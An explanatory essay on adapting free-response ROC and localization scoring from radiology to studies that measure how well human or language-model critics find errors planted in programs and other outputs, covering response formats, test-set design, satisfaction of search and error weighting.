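# Free-response ROC and localization scoring for evaluating critiques with planted errors

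## Why one verdict per output is not enough

Free-response receiver operating characteristic (FROC) analysis is a set of methods for scoring observers who search for an unknown number of targets. Radiology researchers developed most of these methods. A chest film may show several nodules or none, the radiologist may mark any number of suspicious places, and a mark in the wrong place is a mistake even when the patient is ill. FROC analysis combines the marks, the radiologist's confidence in each one and the true positions of the nodules into curves and summary scores that researchers use to compare radiologists or imaging machines.

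Studies of critique in AI research have much the same structure. An investigator takes a piece of work, often written by a language model, inserts errors at known places, and gives it to a critic, who returns a list of objections. The critic may be a person, another model, or a person working with a model. The investigator wants to know how many of the inserted errors the critic found. Objections to correct parts of the work matter too, because someone has to read and check each one.

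Suppose a sixty-line program has six functions of ten lines each. The investigator has inserted three bugs: a loop at line 12 that stops one item early, a reversed comparison at line 31, and a file at line 47 that the program never closes. The critic returns four comments. Two identify the loop and the unclosed file. The other two object to lines 22 and 55, which are both correct, and no comment mentions the reversed comparison.

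### Hits, false alarms and the ROC curve

Each of these outcomes has a name in signal detection theory. Reporting a signal that is present is a hit, and failing to report it is a miss. Reporting a signal when none is present is a false alarm, and reporting nothing when none is present is a correct rejection. The critic of the sixty-line program scored two hits, one miss and two false alarms, but its correct rejections are harder to count.

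These terms come from a simpler experiment, which Metz, Starr and Lusted describe in *Observer Performance in Detecting Multiple Radiographic Signals* (1975). An observer views a series of samples, some containing a signal mixed with noise and others containing only noise. He answers "present" whenever his confidence exceeds a threshold. If he lowers the threshold, he gets more hits and more false alarms, though the signal is no easier to see. A hit rate alone is therefore weak evidence of how well a critic detects errors, because the critic can raise it by complaining more readily.

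The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which radar engineers developed during the Second World War, deals with this by plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold moves. A single session with confidence ratings gives several points on the curve. In *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, Hanley and McNeil (1982) give one reader's ratings of CT images from 109 patients with neurological problems, 51 of them abnormal and 58 normal. The scale ran from 1 (definitely normal) to 5 (definitely abnormal). Each row below counts a wider band of ratings as "abnormal".

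| Ratings that count as "abnormal" | Abnormal images in the band (of 51) | Normal images in the band (of 58) | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 only | 33 | 2 | 0.65 | 0.03 |
| 4 or 5 | 44 | 13 | 0.86 | 0.22 |
| 3 to 5 | 46 | 19 | 0.90 | 0.33 |
| 2 to 5 | 48 | 25 | 0.94 | 0.43 |
| 1 to 5 | 51 | 58 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Joining these points with straight lines, starting from zero on both axes, gives a curve with an area of 0.893 under it. Hanley and McNeil explained to radiologists that this area is the probability that a randomly chosen abnormal image gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen normal one, with ties counting half. The 51 abnormal and 58 normal images make 2,958 pairs. The reader ranked 2,487 of them correctly and tied on 310, for a total of 2,642 with ties counted as half, or 0.893 of all pairs. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Much of the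 area's appeal is that it does not depend on where the reader would draw the line between normal and abnormal.

For some tasks, one verdict per output is enough. Dev Chakraborty, an imaging researcher who developed many of the free-response methods, gives the example of diffuse interstitial lung disease in his textbook chapter *The FROC paradigm and visual search*. The disease spreads through the lung tissue, so a reader who recognizes it has no particular place to point to. A similar case in critique would be an essay written in the wrong language. But most bugs, false citations and broken steps in a proof have a specific location.

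### Right for the wrong reason

Suppose the investigator asks only whether the sixty-line program is faulty. The critic correctly answers yes and earns one hit. A second critic, who finds all three bugs and objects to nothing else, also answers yes and earns one hit. So does a third, who misses every bug and complains about four correct lines.

Philip Bunch and colleagues catalogued ambiguities of this kind in the 1970s. In *A brief history of FROC paradigm data analysis*, Chakraborty (2013) describes the best known, in which a reader misses the real lesion and marks a healthy spot on the same image. ROC analysis records these two mistakes as a true positive because the reader correctly judged the image abnormal, though for the wrong reason.

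ROC analysis does have a partial safeguard here, in the images with nothing wrong. A critic who objects at random will object to clean programs as often as to faulty ones, and the area under the curve falls to 0.5. Pure bluffing earns nothing. (The safeguard disappears if every program in the study is faulty. "Faulty" is then always the correct verdict, and the hit rate measures only the critic's willingness to complain.)

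Giving one verdict per output distorts comparisons between critics who are partly right. Suppose each faulty program holds one inserted bug, which critic A finds 60% of the time and critic B 40% of the time. Suppose also that both object to some sound line in 30% of programs, whether or not they have found the bug. If any objection to a faulty program counts as a hit, A's hit rate is 0.60 plus 0.30 of the remaining 0.40, or 0.72. B's is 0.40 plus 0.30 of the remaining 0.60, or 0.58. The gap shrinks from 20 percentage points to 14 because B misses more bugs, so more of its wrong objections are counted as hits. About 31% of B's correct verdicts rest on a wrong objection alone, against 17% of A's. In a plain comparison of two proportions, detecting the smaller gap with the same reliability would take nearly twice as many faulty programs.

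*The FROC paradigm and visual search* makes the same point about expert and non-expert radiologists. Experts' true positives tend to have the correct location, while non-experts' tend to have a wrong one. An analysis that treats both kinds of true positive alike loses statistical power, the chance of detecting a real difference. More readers and more cases can make up for the loss, but both are expensive. An earlier version of the chapter, *The FROC paradigm*, adds the ethical objection that a wasteful study design exposes more patients to imaging than necessary. In critique evaluation, a wasteful design mostly wastes money and expert time.

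Asking the critic to count the errors, instead of asking whether there are any, does not fix this. Metz and colleagues considered a radiograph with two signals. An observer who detects both will answer "two", but so will an observer who misses both and falsely detects two others.

One defence of the single verdict comes from the same group in Chicago. In *Visual detection and localization of radiographic images*, Starr, Metz and colleagues (1975) accepted that the hit rate can change when the observer has to name the right place to get credit, but they argued that a model could predict performance on this harder task from the ordinary ROC curve, and they reported an experiment that confirmed it. Metz and colleagues extended the idea to counting. They prepared 120 radiographs of 2 mm plastic beads, 40 with two beads, 40 with one and 40 with none, and showed them to three radiologists and three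 medical physicists. The predictions followed the results well, although the team knew of no statistical test of the fit and judged it by looking at the graphs. If such predictions held everywhere, collecting locations would be unnecessary.

The counting model's assumptions probably do not carry over to critique. The model divides the image into equal subregions and assumes that the observer examines each one independently. This is reasonable for identical beads in uniform film noise, but bugs differ in kind and difficulty, and a critic who has just found one misused variable will probably look for others. An investigator would also have to collect locations to test the model's prediction, so using a single verdict would save no work.

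### Correct rejections without a total

Scoring every comment separately is not enough to draw an ROC curve, because the false-alarm rate can't be calculated. The investigator can calculate the hit rate, knowing that there are three bugs. But the denominator of the false-alarm rate is the number of occasions on which the critic could have raised a false alarm, and a program has no set number of these.

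The same comments give very different false-alarm rates depending on whether we count lines or functions. The program has 57 correct lines and the critic objected to two of them, a rate of 3.5%. Each of the three bugs is in a different function, which leaves three functions with nothing wrong, and the critic objected to two of those, a rate of 67%. Neither unit fits what critics write. A comment can concern a single character, the way two distant lines interact, or a missing check, and one line can draw several unrelated objections.

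In radiology, the equivalent mistake is to divide the area of the image by the area of a lesion and treat the result as the number of places where a mark could go. Chakraborty calls this incorrect and naive in *Empirical plots from FROC data*, another chapter of his textbook, because lesions are not equally likely everywhere, they vary in size, and radiologists do not attend equally to every part of the image. He regards the last reason as perhaps the most important, and it applies directly to code, since programmers skim import statements and read loops more slowly.

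The investigator can count the inserted bugs that the critic misses, because she put them there, but she cannot count the sound lines that it correctly clears. If the critic suspects a sound line and then decides that it is fine, its report contains no record of that correct rejection. A reader cannot distinguish the line from one that the critic never looked at. Free-response methods therefore leave correct rejections out and use denominators that the investigator does know, such as the number of programs in the study.

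### From tones to chest films

The problem arose before free-response methods were used in radiology. Egan, Greenberg and Schulman (1961), in *Operating characteristics, signal detectability and the method of free response*, had people listen to two minutes of noise in which a weak tone sounded several times at random intervals. The listeners did not know when the tones would come or how many there would be. They pressed a single key whenever they heard a tone and gave no confidence ratings. The investigators had difficulty dividing the presses meaningfully into hits and false alarms. They asked the listeners to be stricter in some series and laxer in others, and built a model that related the rate of pressing to the underlying rates of hits and false alarms. Two experiments supported the model.

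Miller, also working on hearing, introduced the FROC curve in 1969. The version that radiology adopted plots the share of targets found against the number of false marks per image as the confidence threshold falls. The vertical axis stops at 1, but the horizontal axis has no fixed end because a reader can make several false marks on one image.

Bunch and colleagues brought the method to imaging in 1977 and 1978, with an experiment that *The FROC paradigm* recommends as a template. They drilled 10 to 20 small holes at random positions in each of ten 5 cm square Teflon sheets, then covered the sheets with a thick plastic block to make the holes harder to see on an x-ray. They adjusted the exposure until observers in preliminary trials could correctly locate about half the holes at their lowest level of confidence. Between exposures they rotated, flipped or replaced sheets so that observers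 could not rely on memory. Each radiograph showed four sheets side by side, and the team used one radiograph for training and five for data. They told the observers that a sheet might hold anywhere from 0 to 30 holes. The observers marked the holes they saw on a transparent overlay and rated each mark from 1 to 4. Bunch compared the overlays with high-contrast radiographs of the same sheets and counted a mark as correct if it fell within about 1 mm of a hole. The four ratings gave four points per observer, and the team drew the curves through them by hand because they had no method for fitting curves.

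In 1986, Chakraborty and colleagues at the University of Alabama at Birmingham applied the method to chest imaging. They compared a prototype digital chest unit with a conventional one, and their readers marked suspected nodules in grease pencil on an acrylic sheet over the screen. A second study soon applied the method to a dual-energy system from the same manufacturer. Chakraborty counts the Birmingham study as the first application to a clinical problem, but in a later textbook chapter he calls it "quasi-clinical", which is more exact because the "patient" was a model of a human chest with simulated lesions superimposed.

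The early imaging experiments planted their targets, as critique studies do, so the experimenters knew where the targets were. But for decades there was no accepted method for analyzing the results, mainly because the number of marks on an image is random and varies with the reader, the image and the machine.

### Corresponding terms

Radiology and critique research use different words for the same things. The critique terms are in the left column.

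| Critique | Radiology | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Image, case | The piece of work under criticism: an answer, a program, a paper |
| Critic | Reader, observer | The person, model or team that looks for errors |
| Planted error | Lesion | A flaw that the investigator inserted at a known place |
| Clean output, faulty output | Non-diseased case, diseased case | An output with no planted error; an output with at least one |
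| Flag | Mark | One claimed problem, with its place in the output |
| Confidence rating | Rating | How sure the critic is that a flag points to a real error |
| Match rule | Proximity criterion, acceptance radius | The rule for deciding whether a flag has found a planted error |
| Matched flag | Lesion localization (LL) | A flag that meets the match rule for a planted error |
| Unmatched flag | Non-lesion localization (NL) | A flag that does not |

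Chakraborty strongly discourages calling individual marks true or false positives, because those terms already describe verdicts on whole images and the two levels are easy to confuse. In critique research, "unmatched" is also preferable to "false" because a flag that matches none of the planted errors may still correctly identify an error that was already in the output.

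## Choosing what the critic is asked to report

Before collecting any data, the investigator must decide what the critic will report. *The FROC paradigm and visual search* describes four response formats that radiology researchers currently use. In the ROC format, the reader gives one rating for the whole image. In the localization ROC (LROC) format, the reader gives the same rating and marks the single most suspicious place. In the region-of-interest (ROI) format, the investigator divides the image into regions and the reader rates each one. In the free-response format, the reader marks and rates any number of places. All four have counterparts in critique, and the same critic can score well in one format and very poorly in another.

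The sixty-line program from earlier has bugs at lines 12, 31 and 47. This time the critic rates its confidence in each of its four flags from 1 to 4, with 4 the most confident. It gives a 4 to line 22, which has no bug, a 3 to the loop at line 12, a 2 to the unclosed file at line 47, and a 1 to line 55, which also has no bug. As before, it misses the reversed comparison at line 31. The table shows what the investigator would record under each format for this program and for a clean one in which the critic finds nothing suspicious.

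| Format | Request to the critic | Record for the program with three bugs | Record for the clean program |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROC | "Is this program flawed?" | One high rating: a correct verdict | One low rating |
| LROC | "Is it flawed, and where is the likeliest flaw?" | One high rating and line 22: a correct verdict with a wrong location | One low rating and a place that the critic had to pick anyway |
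| ROI | "Rate each of the six functions" | Ratings of 1, 4, 5, 1, 3 and 2, with bugs in the second, fourth and fifth functions | Six ratings of 1 |
| Free response | "List every problem you find and rate each one" | Two matched flags (3 and 2), two unmatched flags (4 and 1), one missed bug | An empty list |

The function ratings run from 1 to 5 because a critic who must rate every function needs a bottom grade for "nothing suspicious here". In free response, the critic can leave a place unmarked instead.

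### One verdict, with or without a place

Although the ROC format ignores location, it suits a study of the output as a whole. Dodd, Wagner and colleagues (2004), in *Assessment Methodologies and Statistical Issues for Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Lung Nodules*, give the example of software that only has to pick out people who need a follow-up scan. Finding every nodule is not immediately important there, so the patient is the natural unit. The format also has the advantage that the investigator needs to know only whether a patient has a nodule, not where it is. This advantage disappears in a study with planted errors, because the investigator chose where to put them.

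LROC adds one location to the rating. A reader must mark exactly one place on every image, even when nothing looks suspicious. Starr and colleagues worked with this kind of response in 1975, and Swensson proposed a unified way to measure detection and localization from it in 1996. On a clean output, only the rating is useful. On an output with three errors, the critic can get credit for at most one, and in the example it gets none because its top objection is wrong.

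How much a limit of one mark loses depends on how many errors an output usually contains. *The FROC paradigm and visual search* gives figures from breast screening at the University of Pittsburgh, where about 90% of cases drew no marks and about 90% of the rest drew only one. The limit would therefore remove marks from about 1% of those cases. For a program with three bugs, it would discard most of what a good critic would report.

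The request in critique closest to LROC is "name the first wrong step", but it differs in two ways. First, the critic reports the earliest error, whereas an LROC reader reports the most likely one. Asking for the earliest error often makes sense in a proof, because a slip at step 4 may spoil everything after it, so the first error has a definite place even when nobody can say how many errors there are. But a critic who misses step 4 and correctly objects to an independent mistake at step 9 gets no credit. Second, the critic can usually answer "none". This is more natural than forcing a choice, but the investigator then has no best guess for the outputs the critic passed, and can't tell whether a more suspicious critic would have named the right step.

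### Rating every step

Obuchowski, Lieber and Powell proposed the ROI format in 2000 and applied it to mammography. The regions might be the four quadrants of an image or the five lobes of the lungs. The analysis treats each region as a small ROC case, ignores location inside it, and averages over regions and patients. The investigator can define a region by name, such as "apex of lung", without drawing lines on the image, and the number of regions can differ from case to case. In critique, the regions could be the functions of a program, the steps of a derivation or the paragraphs of an essay.

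This format records correct rejections, which free response cannot count, because a low rating for a sound function is a decision that the function is fine. The investigator can then compare the rating of every faulty function with that of every sound one, as Hanley and McNeil did with images. The six functions give nine such pairs. The critic ranks four correctly, ties on one and gets four wrong, so the area under the ROC curve is 0.5, the same as guessing.

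That result depends heavily on the choice of region. If the critic's judgments stay the same but it rates sixty lines instead of six functions, it earns 139.5 of 171 pairs, counting each tie as half, and the area rises to 0.82. Most of the gain comes from lines that the critic never suspected and that few people would. An investigator using this format should fix the regions before seeing any results, and should be wary of comparing scores across studies that divided their outputs differently.

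Dodd and colleagues report that Chakraborty and colleagues also criticized the format for not adequately resembling the clinical task and for penalizing several false positives inside one region no more than one. Similarly, two bugs in one function count as a single faulty region. Some errors belong to no region, such as a missing check, or two functions that are each correct but expect different units. A critic that must rate every function also has to consider each one, so the study gives less evidence of what it would have noticed unprompted. "Judge every step" fits best when the output already comes in steps that can be right or wrong separately, and when someone needs to know which steps are safe to keep.

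### An open critique

Free response credits the critic for each of the three bugs it finds and penalizes it for each wrong objection. It provides no information about the places the critic did not flag. Of the four formats, only free response resembles an ordinary review, in which the author submits work and gets back a list of objections.

The length of that list depends on the penalty the critic expects for a wrong flag. *The FROC paradigm and visual search* illustrates this with an imaginary planet where the sun may be anywhere in the sky and thick cloud hides it completely. An observer who can't see the sun will make no marks if he earns a dollar for a correct mark and loses a dollar for a wrong one, but he will cover the sky with marks if wrong ones are free. Similarly, a critic will probably flag more when asked for "every possible problem" than when asked for "problems worth fixing",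 so the request ought to state the penalty for a wrong flag. Confidence ratings are a partial remedy. They let the investigator drop the weaker flags from a long list, but they cannot restore flags that a cautious critic never made.

### The dispute over free response

In radiology, Gur and Rockette (2008) acknowledged in *Performance Assessments of Diagnostic Systems under the FROC Paradigm* that FROC has theoretical and practical advantages in several situations, but objected that investigators rarely discussed its limitations. They saw limitations in its experimental design, data analysis and clinical relevance, and found its results difficult to interpret.

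Chakraborty replied in *Counterpoint to "Performance Assessment of Diagnostic Systems Under the FROC Paradigm"* (2009), disclosing that he had worked on free response since about 1984 and had a stake in it. He conceded that it is ambiguous how close a mark must come to a lesion, and that the summary score may not suit patients whose lesions differ in clinical importance. He also acknowledged that studies with several views of one patient raise problems, and that the simulations used to check the method ignored "satisfaction of search", the tendency to miss further lesions after finding one. He preferred to call these research opportunities and added that most of them affect LROC and ROI studies too.

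He did not concede clinical relevance. A screening radiologist who refers a woman for further tests has to say which breast is involved and where, because the next radiologist and any biopsy depend on it. If the radiologist refers a woman who has cancer but marks the wrong location, the cancer grows and the biopsy is taken from the wrong place.

Location can also change how far a colleague should believe the report. Chakraborty cites Black and Dwyer's work on cancer that has spread to lymph nodes in the chest. Such spread is more likely at one site on the right of the windpipe than at the matching site on the left, so a positive finding on the right leaves a higher probability of disease. If the report omits the location, the reader can't tell which probability applies. The same should hold for critique wherever errors cluster, so a colleague should give more weight to a flag on intricate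 date arithmetic than to an equally confident flag on an import statement.

His more general argument is weaker. He defines clinical relevance as a position on a six-level scale of efficacy, which runs from technical quality through diagnosis, diagnostic thinking and treatment to outcomes for patients and for society. ROC studies are on the second level. Proving a measure relevant requires showing that results at higher levels agree with it, and often they don't. For example, computer-aided mammography looked promising in ROC studies, but some large clinical trials did not confirm this. He argues that because ROC's own relevance is so hard to prove, nobody can claim that it is more relevant than free response. That is fair, but it doesn't show that free response is more relevant than ROC either.

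*Quantifying the clinical relevance of a laboratory observer performance paradigm* later tried to measure relevance directly, and its results suggest that both sides had reason to worry. A panel used additional imaging to judge whether the original clinical readings of 80 chest radiographs had been correct, and 21 radiologists made free-response readings in the laboratory. The researchers then measured how well correctness in the laboratory tracked correctness in the clinic, on a scale where 0.5 means no better than chance. Values were as low as 0.598, which the paper attributes to differences between the two settings. The laboratory scores included both a whole-image ROC area and a location-based one, so the result doesn't favour either format.

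Gur and Rockette's rejoinder, published under the same main title as their first paper, narrowed the disagreement. They accepted that free response can be statistically very powerful when correct localization is part of the question. But they argued that an investigator should start from a clinically relevant question, turn it into a hypothesis and only then pick a method, and that statistical power should count only among methods that answer the question. The same idea appears in the subtitle of a 2017 exchange between Hillis, Chakraborty and Orton, *ROC or FROC? It depends on the research question*. They introduce it by noting that investigators typically use the two methods for different questions.

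### Rejecting an output or repairing it

In critique, the research question depends largely on what happens after the critic reports. If the user discards every rejected output and asks for a new one, he doesn't need to know where the error is. A critic that rejects the sixty-line program but wrongly blames line 22 has still kept a faulty program from being used. Its bad reasons will do harm when they lead it to reject clean programs, and an ROC study with enough clean programs will measure that harm. Gur and Rockette's position is therefore right for this kind of filter.

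If a programmer repairs the program instead, both of Chakraborty's harms occur, because the programmer rewrites line 22, which was correct, and leaves the reversed comparison in place. A whole-output verdict is the wrong measure here because it ignores where the critic located the bug. Even LROC is inadequate when programs hold several bugs, since it scores only one location per program.

Many users fall in between. They want only a decision, but they check the critic's reason before acting on it. If the critic wrongly flags line 22, such a user sees that the line is fine and may accept the faulty program. A correct verdict with a wrong location is then less useful than it appears, and may be useless. LROC is a reasonable choice for these users because they need only one well-placed flag.

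The ambiguity of the acceptance target counts against location scoring in critique. A critic may point to the line where a program crashes when the mistake is twenty lines earlier, and the investigator needs a match rule to decide whether that counts. A whole-output verdict avoids the need to match locations, and rating whole functions makes matching easier. The unequal importance of errors, however, does not favor the single verdict, because the ROC format gives a critic the same credit for calling a program "faulty" whether it noticed an unclosed file or a reversed comparison. Separate flags at least let the investigator weight the two errors differently.

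Free-response results are harder to interpret than a whole-output score, partly because they keep more useful information. Imagine 100 programs with one bug each. Critic A finds 60 bugs and makes 50 wrong flags, while critic B finds 75 and makes 200. No single percentage settles which is better, but B makes ten extra wrong flags for each extra bug it finds. If a programmer needs five minutes to dismiss a wrong flag, that is fifty minutes per extra bug, which is a small amount of time for flight software. A whole-output score would be easier to quote, but it would not contain the information needed for this calculation.

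Critique researchers can also test relevance more easily than radiologists can. They can give the flags to a programmer and check whether the repaired program works. This is equivalent to measuring patient outcomes, but it takes hours instead of years.

### Deriving a verdict from the flags

An investigator can turn flags into verdicts later but cannot do the reverse. The usual conversion takes the highest-rated flag on an output as the rating of the whole output. Bunch and colleagues had already shown, under assumptions that suited their own data, how to derive ROC points from free-response ones. Free response may not always be the safe choice, though, because the derived verdict may differ from the one a reader would have given if asked. Two studies point in different directions on whether the two verdicts match.

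In *Correlation of free-response and receiver-operating-characteristic area-under-the-curve estimates* (2012), Zanca, Hillis and colleagues had four radiologists read 200 mammograms, half of them abnormal, in free response. Eighteen months later the same radiologists gave each image a single rating. ROC areas derived from each image's highest free-response rating had a correlation of only 0.40 (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.58) with those from the single ratings. That is about as weak as the correlation between one reader's results on two different imaging methods. The team concluded that it might be questionable to assume that an image's highest free-response rating matches the single rating a reader would give it.

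In *A comparison of ROC inferred from FROC and conventional ROC* (2014), 45 radiologists read 47 chest radiographs. Half the readers marked nodules first and then rated the whole image, and the other half did the reverse. The derived and direct areas did not differ significantly and correlated at 0.7. But each reader gave both responses to an image together, so could easily keep them consistent. With only ten normal images, the study could also have missed a real difference. The Mammography team's long gap makes its test of the assumption more demanding, but that test had only four readers.

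An investigator who cares about both the verdict and the flags should therefore ask for both. Human critics need a long wait between sessions, or one answer may shape the other. With a language model that keeps no memory between conversations, the investigator can ask for a verdict in one conversation and an open critique of the same outputs in another on the same day.

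## Building the test set and collecting confidence ratings

After choosing free response, the investigator has to build the set of outputs that the critics will read. She decides how many to leave clean, how many errors to plant in each of the others, and how much each error should count. She also needs a usable confidence rating for every flag. Most of these decisions are hard to reverse after the first critic has started work.

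### Clean outputs

An unmatched flag on a clean program is usually a false alarm, unless it marks a real flaw that nobody planted. On a faulty program, an unmatched flag can be harder to classify. If the loop at line 12 stops one item early, a total printed at line 20 may be wrong. A critic who flags line 20 has then noticed a symptom of the planted bug, and it seems harsh to call that a false alarm. The false positive fraction (FPF) avoids this problem because it uses only clean outputs, measuring the share that receive at least one flag.

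A real error may also change how readily a critic complains about other things. In *Satisfaction of Search in Chest Radiography 2015*, Berbaum, Krupinski and colleagues (2015) had 20 radiologists read 64 chest radiographs twice, once with a simulated lung nodule added and once without. Half the radiographs showed another abnormality, such as a broken rib. On the other half, the radiologists wrongly reported such an abnormality 11.5% of the time without the nodule and 7.5% with it, averaging over their strictest and most lenient thresholds. Measuring false alarms only on films with a nodule would therefore have underestimated the rate on clean films by about a third.

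If every output is faulty, FPF has no denominator, and the investigator learns nothing about how the critic treats good work, which may be most of what it reads in practice. Sometimes a shortage of clean cases is unavoidable. *Empirical plots from FROC data* gives the example of software that searches crowd photographs for wanted faces, where almost every photograph may contain a target, and recommends a variant of the summary score for such sets. It recommends the standard weighted score when clean and faulty images are about equally common, so an even split is a sensible default.

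The number of clean outputs matters as well as their share. If a critic flags 20% of clean outputs, a study with 20 of them measures that rate to within about 18 percentage points, and a study with 100 measures it to within about 8.

An even split is rarely realistic, because errors in working programs and abnormalities in screening patients are usually less common than that. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), in *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), allows companies to add extra abnormal cases when they test software that points radiologists to suspicious places, but it warns of two distortions. One is that the share of positive findings that are correct depends on how common the abnormality is. Suppose a critic finds 60% of bugs and makes 30 wrong flags per 100 programs. If 50 of the programs have one bug each, 30 of its 60 flags are right. If only 5 do, 3 of its 33 flags are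 right. The investigator can recalculate this share for any mix if she knows how common errors are in real use.

The other distortion, which the FDA calls context bias, is harder to correct. Readers who realize that a study has an unusual number of abnormal cases may change how they read. In critique, the request alone can reveal that errors are common. "Find the bugs in this program" implies that there are some, whereas "review this program, which may or may not contain bugs" leaves the critic free to return an empty list.

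### Choosing and counting the errors

Reading a program takes time, so planting three bugs in it yields more data per reading than planting one. It doesn't yield three times as much, because a critic who understands a program well tends to find all its bugs, and one who has misread it tends to miss them all. Let ρ be the correlation between the outcomes for two errors in the same output. With *n* faulty outputs holding *m* errors each, the share of planted errors that the critic finds (the lesion localization fraction, or LLF) is about as precise as it would be with

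*nm* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

unrelated errors. The table applies this to 40 programs with ρ set at 0.2 for illustration. An investigator would have to estimate the true value in a pilot study.

| Bugs per program | Bugs planted | Equivalent number of unrelated bugs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 |
| 3 | 120 | 86 |
| 10 | 400 | 143 |

The last column can never exceed 200, however many bugs she adds. As she adds more, they also begin to interfere with one another. A crash at line 12 stops line 31 from running, and two mistakes in the same sum can cancel out. Bunch's team could drill 10 to 20 holes in one Teflon sheet because the holes were alike and the sheet had no other content. Sixty lines of code with ten bugs wouldn't look like a competent programmer's work, and a critic would soon stop giving the author the benefit of the doubt.

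For most critique studies, one to three errors per faulty output is probably a reasonable compromise. The number should vary, and the critic should not know it. In a chest-film trial described in AuntMinnieEurope's *Short-term feedback fails to increase chest CAD effectiveness*, readers knew that an image contained only one nodular opacity. A critic who knows there is only one error has no reason to keep looking after one confident flag.

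The errors should also be hard enough to separate good critics from poor ones. FDA accepts what it calls stress tests, which use cases that are more difficult than usual but still of a kind the software will encounter. It advises against choosing cases based on how the software under test performed on them. The same rule makes sense for critique. If the investigator keeps only the bugs that critic A missed in a trial run, A will look worse than B in the main study even if the two are equally good.

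Developers who use the same test set repeatedly can tune a system to it without intending to. The FDA suggests drawing cases at random from a larger pool that grows over time and limiting how often each case is used. With language models, a published test set and its answers may also end up in the next critic's training data.

### Satisfaction of search

Radiologists have long suspected that satisfaction of search makes them miss further lesions after finding one. Psychologists have found the same kind of error in laboratory searches and call it "subsequent search misses". *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"* (Adamo, Gereke and colleagues, 2021) reviews more than fifty years of work on it.

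Berbaum, Franken and colleagues (1990), in *Satisfaction of Search in Diagnostic Radiology*, developed a way to study the effect in the laboratory. Readers saw the same images with and without a simulated nodule, which never overlapped the real lesions. The team scored only the real lesions and ignored responses to the nodule. Adding the nodule significantly reduced accuracy, measured as the average area under the readers' individual ROC curves (p = 0.025), although the evidence was weaker for a single curve that pooled all the readers (p = 0.08).

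Twenty-five years later, in the 2015 experiment, the added nodule had no detectable effect on accuracy (p = 0.93). At a false-alarm rate of 10%, the radiologists detected about 33% of the other abnormalities with or without the nodule. But they were more reluctant to report abnormalities when the nodule was present, so their correct reports fell from 34.6% to 29.0%, alongside the fall in false ones described earlier. When the team reanalysed its older chest experiments, it found the same reluctance, which nobody had noticed at the time, together with a real loss of accuracy. Berbaum and colleagues concluded that the nature of the effect had changed. They did not know why, but suggested changes in radiology training and practice as a possibility.

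In 2015, misses rose from about 65% to 71%, so counting only missed lesions would have shown the classic effect. The researchers could tell the threshold had moved because they also had confidence ratings and false alarms from images without the abnormalities. *Satisfaction of search from detection of pulmonary nodules in computed tomography of the chest* (Berbaum, Schartz and colleagues, 2013) had reported a similar pattern, with more misses, fewer false alarms and no change in the area under the ROC curve.

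The name "satisfaction of search" suggests that a reader finds something, feels satisfied and stops looking. The evidence for this is mixed. In *Time Course of Satisfaction of Search*, Berbaum, Franken and colleagues (1991) found that readers typically inspected an image for 46 seconds and searched equally long whether it held no lesions, one or two. In *Role of faulty visual search in the satisfaction of search effect*, readers of chest films gazed at the lesions they missed for about as long when a nodule was present (7.8 seconds) as when it was absent (7.45 seconds). In the CT study, however, readers spent less time on the slices with nothing wrong. Adamo and Cox list early stopping as one of three explanations with some empirical support. Another is "perceptual set", in which the first find biases the searcher towards more of the same.

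Pointing out one lesion to a reader doesn't seem to help them find the others. Berbaum and Caldwell, in *Does Computer-Aided Diagnosis for Lung Tumors Change Satisfaction of Search*, tested computer prompts that always marked the nodule and never raised a false alarm, and the satisfaction-of-search effect persisted. A programmer who starts from a model's correct flag might likewise overlook other bugs, so a study of human-model teams needs outputs with more errors than the model finds.

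### Planting the same error alone and in company

Radiologists' habits are a poor guide to what a language model will do. A model might stop after one striking flag, especially if its developers trained it to name the first wrong step, or it might keep producing flags of the same kind. An investigator can test for either behavior by adapting the Iowa experiments and making four versions of each program.

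| Loop error at line 12 | Reversed comparison at line 31 | What the investigator measures |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | Absent | False alarms when there is nothing to find |
| Present | Absent | False alarms next to a real bug |
| Absent | Present | Detection of the comparison alone |
| Present | Present | Detection of the comparison in company |

If the critic finds the comparison error less often when the loop error is present, the loop error has interfered. If false alarms also fall, the critic is probably reporting less readily, like the radiologists in 2015. If false alarms stay the same, it has probably become worse at detecting the comparison error. The loop error must not stop line 31 from running or give any clue to the comparison error, just as the added nodule must not cover the real lesion.

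Human critics need a gap between readings of the same program. The FDA recommends at least four weeks, but the investigator can instead assign the versions to different people. If a language model writes out its reasoning, the length of that reasoning is roughly analogous to search time. The main burden is the number of readings. The investigator needs nearly 400 of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 50%, or fewer if she compares versions of the same programs.

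The single-error versions are needed because a widely used calculation that relies only on two-error programs is biased, as Adamo and Cox and their colleagues pointed out in 2019. It measures how often a critic who found one error first went on to find the other. Suppose a critic finds a loop error 60% of the time and a comparison error 60% of the time, independently and in random order. It finds only the loop error in 24% of programs, and it finds both, with the loop error first, in another 18%. It therefore goes on to find the comparison error in 18 of 42 cases, or 43%. This is well below 60%, even though neither error affected the other, because the calculation leaves out the programs in which the critic found the comparison error first.

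### Weights for unequal errors

The investigator can weight each error by its severity, since a reversed comparison can make every result of a program wrong, while an unclosed file may do no harm for months. The weights within each faulty output add up to one, so every faulty output counts equally, however many errors it contains.

Chakraborty recalls in *Empirical plots from FROC data* that he realized how much uneven lesion counts could matter when a researcher asked him about bone scans, where a patient may have a few lesions or a hundred. The same can happen with programs. If one program in a set of 20 has 30 bugs and the rest have one each, that program supplies 30 of the 49 bugs, and a critic who happens to understand it will look excellent.

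In the sixty-line program, the investigator might give the reversed comparison a weight of 0.6, the loop 0.3 and the unclosed file 0.1. The critic who found the loop and the file scores 0.4, and loses to a critic who found only the comparison and scores 0.6. With equal weights, the first critic wins by two thirds to one third. An investigator who sets the weights after seeing the results can therefore choose the winner, perhaps without realizing it. The FDA asks companies to describe and finalize their scoring process before the evaluation begins, and that process should include the weights.

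Chakraborty suggests basing a lesion's weight on the mortality associated with its type, which researchers can take from epidemiological studies. Few sources this good exist for weighting errors in critique tasks. A company may have records of what past bugs cost to repair. Otherwise, several experts can grade the severity of the planted errors before any critic sees them. If the experts disagree widely, equal weights are easier to defend.

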